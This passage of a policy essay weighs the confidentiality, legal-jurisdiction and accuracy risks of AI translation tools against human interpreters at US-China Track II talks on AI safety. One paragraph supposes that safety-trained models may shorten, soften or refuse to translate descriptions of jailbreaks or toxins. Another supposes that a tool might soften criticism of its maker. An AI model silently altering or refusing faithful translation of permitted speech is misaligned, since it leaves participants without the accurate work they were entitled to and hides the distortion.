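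In Microsoft Teams, a bot sends the meeting's audio to the cloud and returns the translation, according to Microsoft's *Manage Interpreter agent for your organization*. Microsoft says it does not store voice samples, but that promise does not cover transcripts, so the organiser still has to check whether Teams is saving one.

It is harder to find out what the Chinese company iFLYTEK keeps. Its *Privacy and Information Security* is a policy for its websites. iFLYTEK tells owners of one of its recorders that "cloud files will not be deleted simultaneously", apparently meaning that deleting the copy on the device does not also delete the one in the cloud. An organiser would need a contract that covers the meeting product itself.

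Free services are the least trustworthy. In 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Google searches turned up confidential company texts that employees had pasted into Translate.com. Loughborough University's *AI transcription tools* warns that many transcription services also train their models on the audio that users upload.

### Whose law applies

OpenAI lets approved customers choose where it stores their data. If they choose its European region, which includes Switzerland, it also processes the audio there, but if they choose Singapore, it may process the audio elsewhere. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make an American company hand over data it controls, wherever the data is, even if the meeting is held in Geneva.

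Lin also has reason to worry about Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies compel American companies to help them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the general procedures but not each target. Congress extended this power for two years in 2024, so the organiser should check its current status.

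Anna has similar worries about a Chinese tool. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data lawfully. Chinese officials point out that the intelligence law also tells agencies to respect people's rights.

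Government demands are easier to challenge in the American system than in the Chinese one. American companies sometimes fight these demands in court and publish counts of the requests they receive, while outsiders can rarely learn whether a Chinese company has refused one. This difference helps Lin less than Anna, because American law protects foreigners abroad less than it protects Americans. Neither Lin nor Anna has a good reason to accept the other's tool.

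American rules further narrow the choice of Chinese tools, though they vary in what they restrict:

- **Sales to iFlytek.** In 2019 the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List, citing its role in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) requires a licence for exports to the company but does not forbid anyone to use its products.
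- **Use by Texas state employees.** In January 2026, Texas added iFlytek, Alibaba, Baidu and the AI developers Zhipu and Moonshot to the technologies it prohibits for state employees and devices, according to Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). A professor at a state university in Texas could run into this rule.
- **Use on Pentagon contracts.** Contractors may not use AI made by companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when they work on its contracts. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, as Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, explain. iFlytek was not on the list that month, according to AI Analytics' *SpyLedger dossier*.

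The Entity List could still matter to someone who only speaks into an iFlytek microphone, because American export rules cover some unpublished technical information as well as goods. If Anna explains how her laboratory built its safeguards, her words reach a company on the list. Whether this counts as an export depends on what she says, and the rules generally exempt published research. Her laboratory's lawyers would want to know about the microphone before the meeting.

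Lin may also get in trouble at home if an American company stores his remarks, since China restricts sending some kinds of data abroad and punishes leaks of state secrets. A professor can probably discuss published research safely, but a ministry official who drafts rules would have to be more careful.

### A transcript that anyone can search

The Chatham House Rule is easier to keep when participants leave with only a few notes and imperfect memories. If a translation tool saves a transcript, someone can search for a participant's name years later and find everything they said about Taiwan, their ministry or their laboratory's unpublished tests.

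Deleting the names from a transcript gives limited protection because exact words can identify a speaker, especially in a field with few senior people. A remark about holding back a model at 20 per cent would immediately point to Lin's laboratory. The Rule also binds only participants, not a hacker who steals the transcript or the company that stores it.

The wording of the Chatham House Rule does not mention transcripts or AI tools. Chatham House, the London think tank behind the Rule, offers a stricter option, which is to hold an event "off the record". The only definitive text of the Rule is in English, and Chatham House accepts no responsibility for misunderstandings in the translations. If Lin agrees to the Rule after reading it in Chinese, the organiser should state in both English and Chinese what participants may record.

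In 2024 the transcription service Otter automatically emailed an American engineer the transcript of his video call with investors. It included the investors' private conversation after he had left, and he decided not to do business with them. The tool had worked as designed, but nobody had thought about who would receive the transcript. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) advises organisations to switch off automatic sharing. The law firm Duane Morris warns that meeting software increasingly includes such tools, often without users knowing.

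An inaccurate transcript may do more harm than an accurate one. The insurance broker Lockton says that note-taking tools can attribute remarks to the wrong speaker and that participants may never correct the errors. If a transcript attributes an American's criticism of Chinese policy to Lin, he will find it hard to prove a year later that he didn't say it.

Harvard University's *AI Assistant Guidelines* warn that transcripts may become evidence in lawsuits and that the presence of an AI assistant can keep people from participating fully. Reduced participation could damage a Track II meeting even if nothing leaks. Guest and colleagues advise organisers that outsiders may see Americans and Chinese who meet each other as dealing improperly with an adversary, which can hurt their careers. People with that worry will say less when a tool is storing their words, and candour is the main benefit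 of a Track II meeting.

### When the toolmaker is at the table

Many of the companies that make the best translation tools also build the AI systems that safety talks are about. If Anna works for a competitor of OpenAI, her remark about the failed test is commercially useful to OpenAI, which now has it in its logs. Nobody seems to have shown that a provider has exploited meeting audio in this way, and OpenAI's terms would not let it train on the audio. But Anna can't inspect the logs, so she has to trust a competitor not to misuse them.

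The conflict of interest also extends to the translation itself. Suppose Lin criticises OpenAI's safety record through OpenAI's tool, and the English caption softens his criticism. The error may be ordinary, like the ones Ding counted, but Lin's colleagues would have good reason to wonder whether the tool favours its maker. The same doubt would arise if someone criticised Baidu through Baidu's tool.

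Chinese institutions raise the same problem. HongJiang Zhang, one of the Oxford signatories, had chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models and is now on the Texas list. Guest and colleagues describe the academy as a quasi-government organisation. An American participant might be happy to talk to Zhang but refuse to let the academy's software process her words.

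An organiser could choose a translation company with less at stake in the talks, such as the German company DeepL, though that company may rent servers from one with more at stake. Organisers should tell participants who makes the tool and the underlying model, and who runs the servers, before they accept the invitation. Some will decline to use the tool, but that is better than learning during the meeting that a competitor made it.

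### What a human interpreter can promise

Members of AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, promise "the strictest secrecy" about any meeting that is not open to the public. AIIC's *Code of professional ethics* (2018) also forbids them to profit from confidential information, and a disciplinary committee can punish members who break these rules. The American Translators Association (2024) says that an interpreter can be held accountable for a breach, while the rules for machines are still developing and may be unenforceable.

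This protection has limits. AIIC's code binds only its members, of whom there are about 3,000, and candidates for membership. A bilingual doctoral student who interprets has no duty of confidentiality unless the organiser has her sign an agreement. Governments can also put pressure on interpreters. China's intelligence law applies to Chinese interpreters as well as to iFlytek, and Congress could summon an American interpreter.

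After Trump met privately with Vladimir Putin in Helsinki in July 2018, the two governments gave different accounts of what the presidents had agreed. Marina Gross, a State Department interpreter, was the only other American in the room, and some Democrats in Congress tried to question her or see her notes. Segal (2018) reports in *Lawmakers want Trump's interpreter to testify. That might be unethical* that Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee blocked their motion.

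Interpreters' associations objected that no statesman could trust an interpreter who might have to testify. David L. Phillips of Columbia University, however, told Segal that Americans had a right to know what their president had promised on their behalf. *Interpreter Confidentiality* (2018), a statement by NAJIT, an association of American court interpreters, argues that interpreters are an extension of the people they speak for. If so, questioning Gross would have amounted to questioning Trump without summoning him.

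The calls returned in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House. Good Morning America reported that lawyers for two committees planned to discuss subpoenas for Gross and for the interpreter from an earlier meeting in Hamburg. Trump had also reportedly taken an interpreter's notes after at least one meeting. No interpreter testified. A conference interpreter who teaches the subject wrote in The Conversation that she knew of no precedent for making a diplomatic interpreter testify about a meeting.

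She also explained why such testimony might be worthless. An interpreter's notes make sense only while the speech is fresh in her memory, and even a few hours later she may struggle to recall exactly what people said. A committee that obtained an AI tool's transcript would not have to rely on anyone's memory. The limits of a human interpreter's notes and memory therefore protect the speakers even when professional secrecy fails.

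Having each side bring its own interpreter solves another part of the problem. Lin's interpreter may report the whole meeting to a ministry in Beijing, but Lin's colleagues heard the same discussion and could do so too, so the interpreter doesn't give the Chinese side any information it couldn't already get. A commercial translation tool could also give outsiders access to the discussion, including the company that provides it, its subcontractors and the governments with power over them.

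Human interpreters can create the same exposure if they use software. Most speech recognition runs online, according to *Confidentiality for Translators and Interpreters in the Age of AI*, a guide for the profession. A computer-assisted interpreting tool that picks out numbers and names may therefore send the whole discussion to a server. The guide recommends against using speech recognition in confidential settings unless the client explicitly agrees. The organiser should ask the interpreters what software they will use.

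### Mistakes nobody answers for

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because Facebook had translated the "good morning" he posted beside a photograph as "attack them". The newspaper Haaretz reported that no officer who read Arabic had checked the post. Translation software is much better now, but readers still have no reason to check a mistranslation that reads fluently.

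Artificial voices may make this worse. The interpreter in Microsoft Teams imitates each speaker's voice by default, though organisers can choose a neutral voice. If the tool mistranslates Lin, Anna hears a voice close to his own saying something he never said. A human interpreter also speaks in the first person, but her voice reminds everyone that the words have passed through somebody else.

Some tools filter what they translate. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app* reports that the Android version of iFlytek's app removed terms such as "Tiananmen", "independence" and "Xi Jinping" from translations, while Baidu's rival app did not show similar restrictions. The report covers a consumer app, and iFlytek's meeting products may not do the same today. But a filter that removed "independence" regardless of context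 could disrupt a discussion about the independence of safety evaluators.

An American tool could distort the same meeting for a different reason. Developers train general-purpose models to be careful with harmful requests, so a model asked to translate a description of a jailbreak or a toxin might shorten it, soften it or refuse. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with translation tools in meetings. The organiser can test the tool beforehand by having someone read the most alarming paragraphs of the background papers aloud for it to translate.

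Human interpreters can also distort speech on purpose. In 2012 Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, criticised the Syrian government at a summit in Tehran, and the interpreter on Iranian state television replaced "Syria" with "Bahrain". Bahrain demanded an apology. Thousands of people could compare the Arabic speech with the Persian version, and everyone knew which broadcaster was responsible. When a commercial AI model translates a private meeting, participants may not be able to tell whether a sentence is missing because of a filter, a microphone fault or a slow connection.

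A captioning tool also can't ask Anna what she means by "safety case". The participants can ask each other, but only if one of them suspects a problem, and the tool will translate the question and the answer too.

The most awkward problem comes after the meeting. If Lin accepts outside inspections of his laboratory and his ministry objects a week later, he can claim that the machine mistranslated him. If both sides had brought interpreters, Anna's interpreter would have heard his Chinese and could tell the American delegation whether the English was right. With a machine and no recording, the only evidence is the memory of whoever understood both languages. No negotiator seems to have used this excuse publicly yet, but politicians have long blamed human interpreters, whose duty of secrecy makes it hard for them to defend themselves.

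A recording would quickly settle a dispute over what was said, but it would also be the most damaging thing anyone could steal from the meeting. The organiser therefore can't get both full confidentiality and full accountability from the same tool. For Track II talks, it seems better not to record and to put the few points that matter in writing, because the talks bind nobody and depend on people speaking freely.

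### What institutions allow

The clearest recent rules come from the World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency. Under WHO's *External facing* (2026), staff may use AI interpretation in meetings with outsiders only if WHO's language group has tested and approved the tool and someone supervises it under a contract with the provider. WHO's reason is that simultaneous output leaves no time for human review, which creates reputational, confidentiality and legal risks. The supervisor can therefore correct an error only after listeners have heard it.

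WHO is less strict about meetings of its own staff. WHO's *Internal facing* (2026) requires a contract with the provider and a disclaimer, which the host can read aloud or put in the invitation. A separate WHO rule allows approved transcription tools such as Microsoft's but excludes the note-taking services Otter and Fireflies.

The European Parliament has disabled AI features on work devices because of security concerns but declined to name the products, according to Windows Report's *European Parliament Disables AI Features on Work Devices Over Security Risks*. The European Commission has excluded AI agents from its online meetings since April 2025, according to heise online's *EU Commission bans AI agents in online meetings*. *EU Bans Use of AI Assistants in Virtual Meetings* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the rule appeared on a slide about meeting etiquette. The rule was aimed at assistants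 that join calls to take notes, and it is unclear whether it also covers translation bots.

Interpreters don't reject the tools outright. *A Guide To Help You Talk to Interpreting Clients About AI* describes a decision tree that an AIIC working group drew up for clients. The tree takes into account the format, the languages and the need for confidentiality, and suggests that a tool might suit one scripted speaker but not a lively panel. AIIC's members have a stake in this advice because they would lose work to these tools, but Ding's results are consistent with it.

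Neither the UN Secretariat nor any foreign ministry seems to have published rules comparable to WHO's for AI translation in negotiations, though ministries may have internal ones. Organisers of AI safety talks can adapt WHO's rules, but WHO is mainly concerned with its own data and reputation. A Track II host must also satisfy two groups that distrust each other's technology.

### Four partial remedies

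A translation model that runs offline on a laptop needs no provider, so no company holds logs that a foreign court could demand. The organiser can test whether the model runs offline by switching off the internet connection and checking that the captions continue. Some apps work offline only part of the time. Sayee's *Privacy Notice*, for example, says the app completes translation on the user's phone or tablet "where possible". An app might also upload its files when the laptop reconnects, so someone from each side should watch the organiser erase them before then.

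Models small enough for a laptop are likely to make more mistakes than those in a data centre. Alibaba's Qwen models are free to download and good at Chinese, but the Pentagon's ban is based on who developed a product, so it may cover them even when they run offline. Whoever owns the laptop still controls it, so a Chinese delegation will question whether it can trust an American machine.

The organiser can ban recordings, disable saved transcripts and collect phones at the door. These measures avoid leaving a searchable file in the room, but they don't remove any logs that a cloud provider keeps. They are also hard to enforce, since a single participant's device can record the whole meeting. Clifford Chance warns of AI recorders shaped like tie clips and credit cards, as well as smart glasses.

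A bilingual monitor can check AI-translated captions as she would check an interpreter, and participants can ask her what a speaker actually said. She will still miss some errors, and people who can do this well are nearly as scarce as interpreters, so the organiser may save little money compared with hiring them.

At the end of each session, the group can write down, in both languages and without names, the few points that someone might later repeat to a government. This lets Lin correct his supposed promise about inspections before he flies home. A bilingual person must check both versions, because if the same tool translates the summary, it may repeat a mistake and seem to confirm it. The method also misses everything that nobody thought important enough to write down, including the objection missing from the morning's captions.

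The remedies work best together, but even then they suit some meetings better than others. The table is a reasonable starting point for organisers. The recommendations are stricter than WHO's rules for private meetings because participants in AI safety talks may come from rival companies as well as rival countries.

| Meeting | Acceptable tools | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public speech | Any AI translation tool the organiser has tested | Show the speaker's own words beside the translation |
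| Open workshop on published research | A commercial tool with a business contract | Tell participants who makes it, switch off saved transcripts and have a bilingual moderator |
| Private Track II discussion | Human interpreters, with offline captions as an extra if everyone agrees | No recording, and written confirmation of key points |
| Session on unpublished test results or security holes | Human interpreters only | No online software in the booth, and phones outside the room |
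| Drafting a joint statement | Human interpreters, and an offline tool for a first draft of the translation | Bilingual people from both sides compare the final texts |
| Official talks between governments | Each side's own interpreters | Any AI aid needs the consent of both governments |
| Meals and travel | A phone app, preferably offline | Practical matters only, such as bus times and allergies |
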